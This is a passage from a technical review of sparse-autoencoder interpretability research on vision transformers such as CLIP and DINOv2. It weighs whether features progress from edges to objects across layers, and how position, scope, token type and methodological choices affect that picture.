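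The brain data came from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Mao and colleagues trained a dictionary on each layer of several image models and ran the same photographs through the models. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they searched all the layers for the feature whose activity across the photographs was most similar to the voxel's. They then assigned the voxel to that feature's layer.

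Early visual areas mostly matched early layers, and later, more selective areas mostly matched late layers. This held broadly for CLIP, DINOv2, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images), SAM (which learns to outline objects) and a supervised transformer. Nobody had to decide what any feature meant, so the result gives the progression some support that doesn't depend on labellers' expectations.

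The support is modest. In CLIP, the similarity between a voxel and its best feature averaged only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The paper also scores how well each model's order follows the brain's, and its scores of 0.87 to 0.94 look more impressive than they are. The score is the cosine similarity

$$b = \frac{l \cdot C}{\lVert l\rVert\,\lVert C\rVert},$$

where $l$ is 0 for each voxel in an early area and 1 for each voxel in a later one, and $C$ lists the layer assigned to each voxel. Suppose that every voxel matched the same layer, so that the model had no order at all. The score would still be $\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the share of voxels in later areas. If that share were one half, the score would be 0.71. The maps of which layer matches which area are therefore better evidence than the score.

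Those maps contain exceptions. In both CLIP and the supervised model, the face, body and other high-level areas matched layers 10 and 11 best, not layer 12. SAM's final layer matched early visual areas and a region for scenes, perhaps because outlining objects requires precise information about edges even in a late layer.

Mao and colleagues projected the average activity of each CLIP layer onto a map of the brain. Activity linked to early visual areas appeared first, then faded as activity linked to scenes and bodies grew. In the last layers, the low-level activity returned alongside the high-level activity, so CLIP didn't move steadily from simple to complex. They suggest that the residual stream makes this possible by carrying early information forward. The finding comes from reading average maps, and their CLIP dictionaries used only the class token. The census pooled that token with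 196 patch tokens per image, so a late return of simple information in the class token alone would be hard to see in its counts.

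## The case that transformers also order features by position, scope and token type

Low-level activity returns in CLIP's last layers, which suggests that a progression from edges to objects is an incomplete description of how features change with depth. On the second view, that progression is real but is only one of several trends across the same layers. Features also differ in how precisely they mark a position in the image, whether they track one piece of content or depend on the whole image, and which type of token they fire on. Some of these trends have no counterpart in InceptionV1, because it has no position embeddings, class token or registers.

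This idea predates the use of sparse dictionaries on vision transformers. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found long-range attention heads in the lowest layers, which meant that a transformer could in principle represent image-wide properties from its earliest layers. Their measurements showed how far information could travel in each layer, but not which features the layer contained.

### Detectors for rows, columns and patches

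Some dictionary features fire at a fixed place in the image, whatever appears there. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* searched the supervised model for these position detectors automatically, with a method borrowed from research on language models. The search computes the mutual information between a patch's position and a feature's firing, which is how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the feature fires. Let $f_p$ be the share of images in which the feature fires at patch $p$, and $f$ the average of $f_p$ over all $T$ patches. Then

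$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores zero. The study counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05.

Take a feature that fires on every patch of one column in every image, and nowhere else. On a 14 by 14 grid, $f_p$ is 1 for 14 patches and 0 for the other 182, so $f = 1/14$. With natural logarithms,

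$$I = \tfrac{1}{14}\ln 14 + \tfrac{13}{14}\ln\tfrac{14}{13} \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}.$$

For a feature that fires on exactly one patch, $f = 1/196$ and

$$I = \tfrac{1}{196}\ln 196 + \tfrac{195}{196}\ln\tfrac{196}{195} \approx 0.03 \text{ nats}.$$

A perfect single-patch detector therefore falls below the cut-off. It fires so rarely that knowing the position removes little uncertainty about whether it will fire. A perfect two-patch detector scores 0.057 and passes. The paper describes early detectors for rows, columns and patches, so the patch detectors it found must sometimes fire on a second patch.

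The measure also favours features that fire in many images. A column detector that fires in one image in ten scores 0.02, which is below the cut-off. The search may therefore miss features that combine position with content, such as sky along the top edge. The researchers report that other reasonable cut-offs gave similar results, because the position detectors' scores were well separated from those of all other features.

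In the early layers, the detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers they respond to broad regions, probably because attention mixes positional information between tokens. Together, they cover the whole grid.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a similar change in DINOv2 without using a dictionary. For each layer of a 12-layer model, they trained a linear decoder to predict which of 256 patches a token had come from. The decoder was almost perfectly accurate in the early layers and could recover exact positions up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. The subspace that carried position also shrank to two dimensions, which leaves room for little more than rough horizontal and vertical coordinates. The residual stream preserves the original position signal unless later layers interfere with it, so those layers must either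 cancel part of the signal or add enough other information to obscure it.

The team's dictionary for DINOv2's final layer fits this account. Almost all of its 32,000 features fire selectively, but three fire weakly across the whole dataset and mark the left, right and bottom of the image. Because the two studies used different models and methods, their agreement is good evidence that position follows its own trend across layers, from exact in early layers to approximate in later ones.

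Later features also seem to use position information. The *residual replacement* study traced a layer 3 feature that fires on the left side of objects. Its inputs included a broad position detector in layer 1, which drew on sharper ones in layer 0. In CLIP and DINOv2, the study found that early position detectors contributed to features for the background at the top and bottom of an image, or at the bottom alone. A feature for the left side of an object depends on both position and the presence of an object, so it has no obvious rank on a scale from edges to objects.

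### Why early features follow the patch grid

Early features depend on position in a second way. Each patch token starts with only its own square of the image, so features like the census's corner detector miss patterns that the grid splits. Suppose that a corner is eight pixels wide and tall. If it lands at a random place in the image, it falls entirely inside one 16-pixel patch with probability

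$$\left(\frac{16-8+1}{16}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{9}{16}\right)^2 \approx 0.32 .$$

In the other two-thirds of cases, the grid splits it between two or four tokens.

To join two halves of a corner that fall in different patches, a transformer needs an attention head that links each patch to a particular neighbour, and then an MLP that recognizes the combination. Long-range attention alone isn't enough, which would explain why early features are so local even though the first attention layer can already reach every patch.

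### Local and global features

A feature that fires on dogs may respond to a patch of fur or depend on the entire animal. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this difference information scope. When they shifted the crop of a photograph by a single patch, the outlier tokens jumped to other parts of the image, even though most patches still contained the same pixels. Ordinary tokens changed much less. Ro and colleagues therefore based their measure of scope on stability under a small shift, which they took as a sign that a feature represents local content.

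They compute the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) of a feature in four steps:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Enlarge each image until it is one patch wider and taller than the model's input. Cut out two crops, one from the top-left corner and one from the bottom-right. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels, but those patches have different places in the grid and slightly different surroundings.
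3. Run both crops through the model and the dictionary, and record the feature's activation on each shared patch.
4. Scale each map of activations so that it sums to 1. Then compute the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two maps, which is the smallest total amount of movement that turns one into the other.

The score averages the distances over the five images and divides by the diagonal of the shared grid:

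$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5 \times 13\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\,M^{(m)}_{j,2}\big).$$

A feature that fires on the same ear in both crops scores zero. If all its activation shifts three patches sideways each time, it scores $3/(13\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.16$.

Most features in ViT-B/16 had low scores, and a separate group had high scores. Ro and colleagues set the boundary at 0.14, equivalent to an average shift of about 2.6 patches, which gave 17,329 local features and 7,247 global ones. In two versions of CLIP's larger ViT-L, one of which takes 336-by-336-pixel images, 15% and 32% of features were global.

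The names slightly overstate what the score measures, which is how closely a feature stays with particular pixels, not how much of the image it uses. A face detector that combines evidence from a whole head but always fires on the nose would count as local. Many position detectors would also count as local. For example, a feature that always fires in the fifth column moves by only one column relative to the pixels, which gives a score of about 0.05.

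In ViT-B/16, the global group activated far more strongly on outlier tokens, averaging 83 on them and under 2 on other tokens. The local group averaged 10 on outlier tokens and 32 on the others. The global features may therefore be a large part of what outlier tokens store about the image.

Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's share of the reconstruction from CLIP's final patch tokens to see what the group contributes. They trained linear models on the result for three tasks: classifying ImageNet images, labelling every pixel by category (segmentation) and estimating the distance to every pixel (depth). In the table, higher is better for accuracy and segmentation, and lower is better for depth error.

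| CLIP model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | Global | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | Local | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | Global | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | Local | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
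| | Global | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | Local | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the local features cut the segmentation score by 38% to 55%, while removing the global ones barely changed it. Local features matter for tasks that need detail at each point. But the local group is much larger and supplies most of the activity on ordinary patches, and the experiment has no control that removes an equally large random group. Some of the drop may just reflect how much of each token was removed. In the depth test, the linear model also received the unaltered class token with every patch, so it could still use global information after the global features were removed.

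The results were less clear for classification, where removing either the local or the global features raised accuracy in the 336-pixel model. Removing the local features raised it more. Global features alone can evidently identify objects well in that model, even though they rarely indicate where the object is.

These CLIP dictionaries cover only the final layer, so they show that many local features are still present at the end of the network but not how common those features are at other depths. Ro and colleagues found similar groups in DINOv2, in a supervised model and in another model trained on image-text pairs, again at a single layer of each. Global features of this kind probably become common only after the early layers, because that is where Darcet and colleagues saw outlier tokens emerge.

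Joseph and colleagues provide some indirect evidence to the contrary. They removed CLIP features for a misleading cue, one layer at a time, to see where this improved classification most. In one dataset, the cue was the land or water behind a bird. In another, it was blond hair in photographs that CLIP had to sort by gender. Removing background features helped most in layer 2, and removing hair features in layers 7 and 8. They suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easiest to separate early, before they mix with other information.

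This only weakly supports the idea that image-wide features appear early. The gain in layer 2 was small, with accuracy on the worst-affected group of birds rising from 22.4% to 24.6%. When the researchers accepted larger losses in other groups, the best layer moved to layer 5 for backgrounds and layer 9 for hair. Water and grass are also textures, so the ordinary progression would put them early too.

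### Borders and depth cues in the last layer

Late layers represent more than objects and scenes. Fel and colleagues measured how much each feature in DINOv2's final layer matters for particular tasks. They trained a linear model for each task, then multiplied each feature's average activation by the alignment between the feature's direction and the model's weights.

The 50 most important features for segmentation all fired along the edges of objects, such as the outline of an animal's ear or the side of a tower. For depth, the researchers removed one kind of cue at a time from images, for example by blurring away shadows or smoothing out texture while keeping outlines. They then compared how the 100 most important depth features responded. They found three families of features, which responded to converging perspective lines, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to sudden changes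 in fine detail. Some features responded to a mixture of cues.

The family of features for changes in fine detail resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, but it appears at the very end of DINOv2. The residual stream may have carried it there from an earlier layer, but a linear model can still use the information.

Classification relied on more varied features, including a type that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". An Elsewhere feature for rabbits fires across the picture except on the rabbit. Removing the rabbit stops the feature from firing on the background, so it must depend on information from another part of the image.

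Someone labelling this feature from its active patches would probably call it background, so some of the census's background features may be Elsewhere features. Checking would require removing the object and rerunning the model, which is much more work than looking at examples. Two features with the same visible pattern may respond to different things, so scope can affect the labels.

### How the class token fills up

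In CLIP's 12-layer ViT-B/32, patch tokens have 300 to 700 active features. Joseph and colleagues found that the class token starts with few active features and gains many around layers 6 and 7. This fits with Raghu and colleagues' finding that the early layers change the class token little.

The researchers also trained dictionaries on what the first six MLPs add to the residual stream. With their strongest sparsity penalty, the first MLP's dictionary used an average of 57 features per token, but only 3 on the class token. The sixth MLP's dictionary used 368 and 31, which rose to 1,841 and 1,285 with a penalty ten times weaker. In the first layers, the class token uses far fewer features than average at every penalty, but the layer at which its count approaches the average depends heavily on the penalty.

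In DINOv2, the early class token holds even less information about the image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a separate dictionary and a linear classifier on the class token at each layer of a 40-layer model. In the early layers, the dictionaries reconstructed the token almost perfectly with very few active features, but the classifiers couldn't identify the image. The class token starts as the same vector for every image, so a dictionary can reproduce it without learning anything about the image.

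Class tokens and patch tokens should therefore have different depth profiles. Patch tokens contain plenty of lines and colours for the first layers to detect, while the class token collects information that the patch tokens have already processed. In DINOv2, the class token goes from representing almost nothing to representing object classes, with little sign of an early stage for lines and colours. CLIP's class token does carry some information in early layers, since Mao and colleagues could match some of its activity there to early visual areas of the brain. The census pooled all tokens, so its counts mostly describe the patch tokens.

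In DINOv2's final layer, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that fire only on registers, another type of token. The ones they inspected seemed to represent properties of the whole photograph, such as its lighting, motion blur, artistic style or lens distortion. Only one feature fired exclusively on the class token, and it did so for every image, so it probably just identifies the token. An account that sorts features only by visual complexity, from edges to objects, cannot easily place a feature for motion blur.

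### From single classes to whole categories

The class token's features continue to change after it contains information about objects. ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. For example, grey whales and killer whales both belong to "whale", which belongs to larger categories of animals. Olson and colleagues used this tree to test whether a feature represents a whole category.

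Let $C$ be the set of ImageNet classes on which a feature fires. Let $h$ be the smallest WordNet category that contains all of them, and $L(h)$ the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. The feature's ontological coverage is

$$\mathrm{coverage}(C) = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}.$$

If a feature fires on grey whales and killer whales, and these are the only ImageNet classes in the whale category, its coverage is 2/2 = 1. If it also fires on teapots, the smallest shared category includes both animals and household objects. This category contains much of ImageNet, so the feature's coverage drops almost to zero. Olson and colleagues found a layer 24 feature that fired on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119. The smallest category containing all seven must therefore include 59 classes, so the feature was consistent but far from a general bird detector.

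The measure is harsh, as the teapot example shows, because one stray class can ruin the score of an otherwise sensible feature. It is also too generous to features that fire on only one class, which automatically have a coverage of 1 although they give no information about larger categories.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared coverage across all 40 layers. Of 491,520 dictionary features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. None of the model's 61,440 neurons, here the individual numbers that make up the class token, had coverage that high. There were eight times as many features as neurons, but at the features' rate about 60 neurons would still have exceeded 0.99. It is unclear how many of the 479 features fire on a single class.

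The layer-by-layer results avoid that problem. At layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many unrelated ones. By layer 36, ninety features fired on more than one class and had full coverage. They matched categories such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. These ninety are less than 1% of the 12,288 features in that layer's dictionary, so most features don't correspond neatly to a WordNet category.

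InceptionV1's later layers move from animals in general towards particular species, while DINOv2's class token seems to gain features for broad categories after it already has features for single classes. These findings don't strictly conflict, because they concern different models and measures, and DINOv2 may keep its single-class features while adding the broader ones. But "more abstract" can mean either more specific or more general, and a scale from edges to objects doesn't distinguish these two meanings.

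### Whether these trends compete with the progression

Nearly all of this is compatible with the first view. A single feature can fire on a patch token, follow local content and represent a dog's ear. The census included a category for positional features and still showed colours and lines early and objects late. The first view describes how the mix of features changes across layers, so simple features can persist in late ones. Border features in DINOv2's last layer are therefore no more of a problem for it than the texture detectors in InceptionV1's late layers. The class token also fits, because its object classes and categories appear late.

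This reply works as a defence of the progression, at least for patch tokens, but the other trends still add information. We couldn't infer just from a layer having mostly object features that exact positions fade after layer 8, or that the class token is nearly empty for much of the network.

The case is strongest for position and token type, which researchers have tracked through the layers. It is weakest for scope, because the best measure, the Contextual Dependency Score, has been computed mainly on final layers. Computing it at every layer, for features that people have already sorted into lines, textures and objects, would help show whether scope is distinct from complexity. Scope might be little more than another name for complexity if nearly all the early features were local and nearly all the global ones were late objects. It would be a separate trend if object features at the same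 depth split into local and global groups, and the split changed from layer to layer.

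## The case that the measured progression depends on the method

Researchers who use dictionaries to compare layers decide how many features to allow, which images to show for each feature and how to label it, and some of these decisions differ from layer to layer. On the third view, these decisions could make a stage of the progression appear, move or vanish while the model stays the same. People who hold this view can accept that early and late layers differ. They question how much of the familiar sequence, from lines through textures to objects, comes from the model and how much comes from the way people examine it.

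### Patches and whole images

The early stage is the easiest to miss, because features that fire on a single patch are hard to recognize from whole photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes whole-image displays as the common practice in vision research. The early features of the same dictionary could therefore seem meaningless when displayed as whole images, but seem to represent lines and colours when displayed as patches.

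The rule for choosing the images matters too. Take a feature that detects short diagonal lines, and let $z_p$ be its activation on patch $p$. Researchers can rank images by the strongest patch or by the average over all patches:

$$\max_p z_p \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{196}\sum_{p} z_p .$$

A photograph with one perfect diagonal line, which activates the feature at 10 on a single patch, scores 10 when images are ranked by maximum patch activation and about 0.05 when they are ranked by the mean. A woven cloth that activates the feature at 1 on every patch scores 1 either way, so it ranks below the line by maximum but above it by mean. A labeller who sees a row of fabrics will write "texture", so the ranking rule alone can change the feature's label from "line" to "texture".

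Defenders of the progression can argue, mostly correctly, that patch displays reveal early features rather than create them. If a feature fired on unrelated patches, cropping those patches would not make them look alike, and raters in the blind test did find early dictionary features easy to interpret. But crops are biased towards simple patterns, because a square 16 pixels wide has little room for anything except a line, a colour or a texture. If a feature responds to the outline of a whole animal, its crops will show short edges. Researchers could check for this by blanking out everything around the patch and seeing whether the feature still fires.

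In the late layers, labellers may have chosen "object" in doubtful cases because the census display showed ImageNet class names, which mostly refer to objects. Relabelling a sample of late features with the names hidden would show how much the names affected the labels.

### When fur is a texture and when it is a dog

Dog fur fits the census's definitions of both a texture (a repeating pattern) and an object (a concrete, identifiable thing). In explaining how the supervised model recognizes a tabby cat, the same team describes features in layers 1 and 2 as fur texture and one in layer 9 as animal fur. The layer 9 feature may respond only when an animal is present, while the early ones may respond to any fine streaks. But most fur in ImageNet is on an animal, so the maximally activating patches could look much the same for both kinds of feature.

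Other categories also overlap. In a DINOv2 example, the team describes the gaps between typewriter keys as lines in layers 0 and 1 and as textures in layers 2 and 3. A feature for clear sky could count as a colour or as an object, since the definition of an object includes the sky. Labellers' expectations about early and late layers could most easily influence the labels in cases like these, making the boundary between the texture stage and the object stage look sharper.

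Testing a feature on images of a fur coat and a hairless dog would help show whether it detects fur or dogs, because each has one property without the other. More photographs of typical dogs would not, because they have both. Researchers studying InceptionV1 learned something similar when a spoon activated a neuron that had appeared to detect dog heads.

Automatic scores avoid the labeller but can favour late features even more. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, score a feature's "semantic purity" from the 16 images that activate it most. They turn each image's class label into a vector $t_i$ with CLIP's text encoder and average the similarity over all pairs:

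$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{120}\sum_{i<j}\cos(t_i,t_j).$$

A feature counts as pure if it scores above 0.75. A perfect detector of vertical lines could fail this test because it might select fences, radiators and zebras, whose names have little in common. With a score based on class names, features would seem to become more interpretable with depth even if every early feature were perfectly clear. The threshold also needs a baseline from random sets of images, since CLIP may give fairly similar vectors to unrelated class names.

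Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, offer a better test. They used photographs that people had already annotated, some with the colours, shapes and patterns of birds' body parts and others with everyday objects. For each annotated concept, they searched for the feature, or up to three features, whose firing best matched the annotation. They then edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the added property fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the same for the removed property, the score is

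$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

A dictionary whose features always switched on and off correctly would score $1-(-1)=2$. The score was almost zero for an untrained dictionary and for random activations. Several established metrics were much worse at distinguishing trained dictionaries from untrained ones. One measure of whether features respond to a single concept barely separated the two, and another did not separate them on the bird photographs. A third, which measures whether a dictionary keeps similar images close together, gave the untrained dictionary a higher score than the trained one.

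Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries for the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for a whole image, so their results don't show how features change from layer to layer. But their bird annotations include colours and patterns as well as shapes, so applying the edits at every layer could show where features for each kind of property respond best, without anyone having to decide whether a feature looks like a texture.

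### How large and how sparse

Dictionary size can change both what counts as a feature and what share of a layer's features each type makes up. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which a dictionary may split into one feature for the stripes and another for the belly. In a hypothetical layer with 100 colour features and 100 object features, a larger dictionary might split every object feature into three and leave the colour features alone. The share of object features would then rise from 50% to 75%, although the model hasn't changed.

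This is a concern for the census because the team chose the size and sparsity of each layer's dictionary separately. Identical settings would also have biased the comparison, because the deeper dictionaries would have left more of the signal unexplained. The best check would be to label dictionaries of several sizes at the same layer. Still, splitting only multiplies the object features a layer already has, so it could exaggerate a rise in objects but is unlikely to produce the whole change across layers from mostly colours and lines to mostly objects.

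Sparsity can vary even more. For their dictionaries of ordinary photographs, Suresh and colleagues set the L1 penalty at 0.4 in layer 3 and at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in layer 11. The average L0 ranged from 758 to 1,142, and in eleven of the twelve layers it exceeded 768, the number of values in each token's vector. A set of 768 suitably chosen directions can rebuild any such vector exactly, so reconstruction required little selectivity in which features were active. The features might be quite different at an L0 of 50.

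A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, and the fourth, TopK, which the census used, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

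If this carries over to photographs, dictionaries will find common colours more reliably than rare objects such as freight cars. Object features would then look scarcer than they are, but probably at every depth, so this wouldn't obviously create a rise across layers. It would be harder to conclude that a layer has no object features, because the objects may be too rare for the dictionary to find their features.

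Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries are not always better, and they recommend moderate sizes. Among TopK dictionaries for the bird photographs, matches with the annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 features, compared with 49,152 for Suresh and colleagues, though a dictionary for individual tokens may need more features than one for whole images.

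### Different seeds, different features

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries on the same data with four seeds. To compare two dictionaries of $n$ features, they paired each direction $d_i$ in one with a direction $d'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gave the highest average similarity:

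$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

TopK dictionaries for DINOv2 scored about 0.5. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the features recur when the seed changes. The average score would also be 0.5 if every feature had only a loosely similar match, so we can't infer from the score how many features recur exactly.

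To fix this, they require every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. This made the dictionaries much more stable, and the looser version reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries do. However, a badly chosen constraint could make every run repeat the same mistake, so agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy. Brzozowski and Chung later traced the stability to how training starts and to the metric used to measure it.

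Similar directions may still do different things in the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing a feature from every token at one layer and recording the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Li then removed the feature's best match from a dictionary with another seed and recorded the change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

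with the sums running over a set of test images. In other words, the two changes could differ by at most half the size of the first.

| Model and layer (of 12) | Features in dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP (an image-text model similar to CLIP), layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

These agreements reflect something in the model rather than chance. No pair passed when the second dictionary had fixed random directions, and almost none did when it had learned from random vectors with the same overall statistics as the real activations. But halving the dictionary's size at layer 11 changed the result by about 29 percentage points, roughly as much as moving from layer 6 to layer 11. The layer 6 dictionaries also had 552 active features per token, compared with 76 for the smaller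 ones at layer 11, so depth may not be the only reason for their low score. Li trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images, and more data might change the rates.

The profile could be stable even if individual features aren't, because two dictionaries could have different object features but the same share of them. Labelling dictionaries trained from several seeds at a few layers would test this directly. Li tried to check whether features that passed kept the same name across seeds, but could name too few features with the available object annotations to tell.

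Most of this evidence, like most work on vision dictionaries, comes from the middle or end of the network. The early stage has had fewer tests of stability or of agreement with annotations. The best evidence for the early stage is the tuning curves of curve detectors in the supervised model's second layer, because they were measured with controlled drawings. Researchers who label neurons without a dictionary find a similar order, so dictionary training is probably not the only cause of the progression.

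### Dictionaries trained on noise

To study hallucination, in which a model produces content that its input doesn't support, Suresh and colleagues fed 1.3 million images of pure noise to a CLIP ViT-B/32. Every colour value was drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. For each of the twelve layers, they trained an L1 dictionary with 49,152 features on that layer's activations. They then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP and, for each feature in a random sample, looked at the 16 photographs with the highest average activation.

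The features still followed the familiar order. The paper shows three per layer, which Suresh and colleagues describe as follows:

| Layer | What the photographs had in common |
|---|---|
| 3 | The last patch in each row; repetitive patterns like those of dishrags; water behind birds |
| 4 | Folded fabric; mesh; grass |
| 5 | Clouds and water; soft, clumped food; printed text |
| 6 | Furry dogs; cheeseburgers and similar food; watermarks |
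| 7 | Upright dogs; mountain peaks; crowds |
| 8 | Fingers holding things; dog ears; odometers |
| 9 | Shiny surfaces; snow; bookshelves |
| 10 | Owls and birds of prey; mountain landscapes; daisy-like flowers |
| 11 | Sharks; vaulted interiors; small furry dogs |
| 12 | Jack-o'-lanterns; elephants; cat faces |

Many of the sampled features passed the purity threshold. In a stricter test, the researchers added a feature's direction to CLIP's activations for 32 unrelated photographs, at a strength they chose by searching a range of values. The feature passed only if CLIP's label for all 32 changed to the feature's most common class. Some features passed, especially in early and middle layers. Passing doesn't show that a feature represents an object, since a strong enough woven texture might by itself cause CLIP to label a photograph "dishrag".

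The researchers also trained a second set of noise dictionaries with different seeds and compared the concepts in the two sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either set. The index was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 to 6 and 25% in deeper layers. If both sets are the same size, a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of each set also appears in the other, where $J$ is the index. This is about 52%, 25% and 40% for the three groups of layers.

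Suresh and colleagues interpret this as three phases, in which CLIP stays close to the input, then explores many possible meanings, then settles on a more stable set. They connect the middle phase to a separate experiment with shuffled images. Li's low pass rate at layer 6 of DINOv2 also fits a dip in the middle. But CLIP is the same fixed network in both runs, so low overlap between dictionaries shows only that dictionary training found different solutions, not that CLIP was exploring.

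The noise experiment could mean that the order comes from CLIP. Noise contains no elephants, so an elephant feature would have to come from the way CLIP organizes its activations. But the meaning could instead come from the photographs used to name the features. Any direction, even a random one, ranks 50,000 photographs, and the feature is named after the ones that rank highest.

A little algebra shows how the second reading could work. Write the activation vector of a photograph from class $c$ as the average for its class, $\mu_c$, plus a remainder $\varepsilon$. Its score along a direction $d$ is

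$$d\cdot x = d\cdot\mu_c + d\cdot\varepsilon .$$

If CLIP's late layers place photographs of the same class close together, the photographs that score highest along a random direction will tend to come from one class or a few related ones. If the early layers group photographs by colour and texture, the highest-scoring photographs there will have similar colours and textures. An order from textures to objects could therefore appear even if the dictionaries had learned nothing.

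Korznikov and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In a language model, their dictionary reached most of its final accuracy while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. When they forced the directions to stay close throughout training, an automated interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. Suresh and colleagues could check for the same effect by comparing each noise-trained direction with its starting point.

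The order can still be real under the second reading. The researchers used the same 50,000 photographs at every layer, so the photographs alone can't explain why dishrags appear at layer 3 and elephants at layer 12. CLIP must process them differently at different depths. Varying dictionary settings may add to the contrast but seem unlikely to explain all of it. The experiment supports an order in how CLIP responds to photographs. It gives much weaker support to the claim that CLIP represents elephants when it receives noise, because the elephant label came from photographs.

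### The missing controls

A useful control leaves CLIP unchanged and replaces the trained dictionary with a random one. Korznikov and colleagues did this on a small scale, comparing random dictionaries with Joseph and colleagues' trained ones for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They picked features that fired less than 0.1% of the time and compared the photographs that activated them at several strengths. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts than the random ones did. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the researchers concluded that the difference between trained and random features was not always sharp. They gave no scores and did not sort the features by kind, so we don't know whether a random dictionary would reproduce the full progression.

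A second control is to run the same procedure on an untrained vision transformer instead of CLIP. Even with random weights, the model cuts images into patches, adds position embeddings and mixes tokens a little more at each layer, so colours and exact positions might be easy to find in early layers and blurred in later ones. A single feature is much less likely to group elephants of different sizes and in different poses. If the untrained model showed the early stage but not the late one, part of the progression would come from the architecture and the rest from training.

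No vision study appears to have trained sparse dictionaries on an untrained model across layers and sorted the resulting features. For language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from trained and untrained models get similar automatic scores. A high score therefore can't show that a feature came from training, though the two kinds of model may still have different features.

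In the closest work in vision, *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a separate dictionary on each layer's class token at many points during the transformer's training. They counted two features as similar if both features ranked the same images in nearly the same order. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, more often to a shallower layer than to a deeper one. These shifts became rarer as training went on, and the deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly.

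This is evidence that training helps determine where features appear, since the architecture stayed the same throughout. But Järve and colleagues did not count lines, textures and objects, and the class token captures little of what happens in the patch tokens. A study could measure how much of the progression exists before training by extending their method to patch tokens, starting before the first training step, and hiding the layer and training stage from labellers.

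## Whether later features are built from earlier ones

Counting labels at each layer shows the order in which features appear, but not whether the model uses the earlier ones to compute the later ones, as InceptionV1 does with lines and curves. To find out, researchers have to trace how earlier features affect later ones, or change the earlier ones and measure the effect. Results so far show that vision transformers build some features from simpler ones, though the evidence is strongest for curves and weaker for whole objects.

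### Linking features between layers

Researchers could read InceptionV1's connections directly from its weights. In a transformer, attention heads, rescaling steps and an MLP lie between a feature in layer 5 and one in layer 6, so no single weight connects the two. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* estimates the connection from gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly.

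The method treats each layer of the residual stream as a set of dictionary features plus an error term, which is whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. For an earlier feature $u$ and a feature $d$ in the next layer, the importance of the connection is

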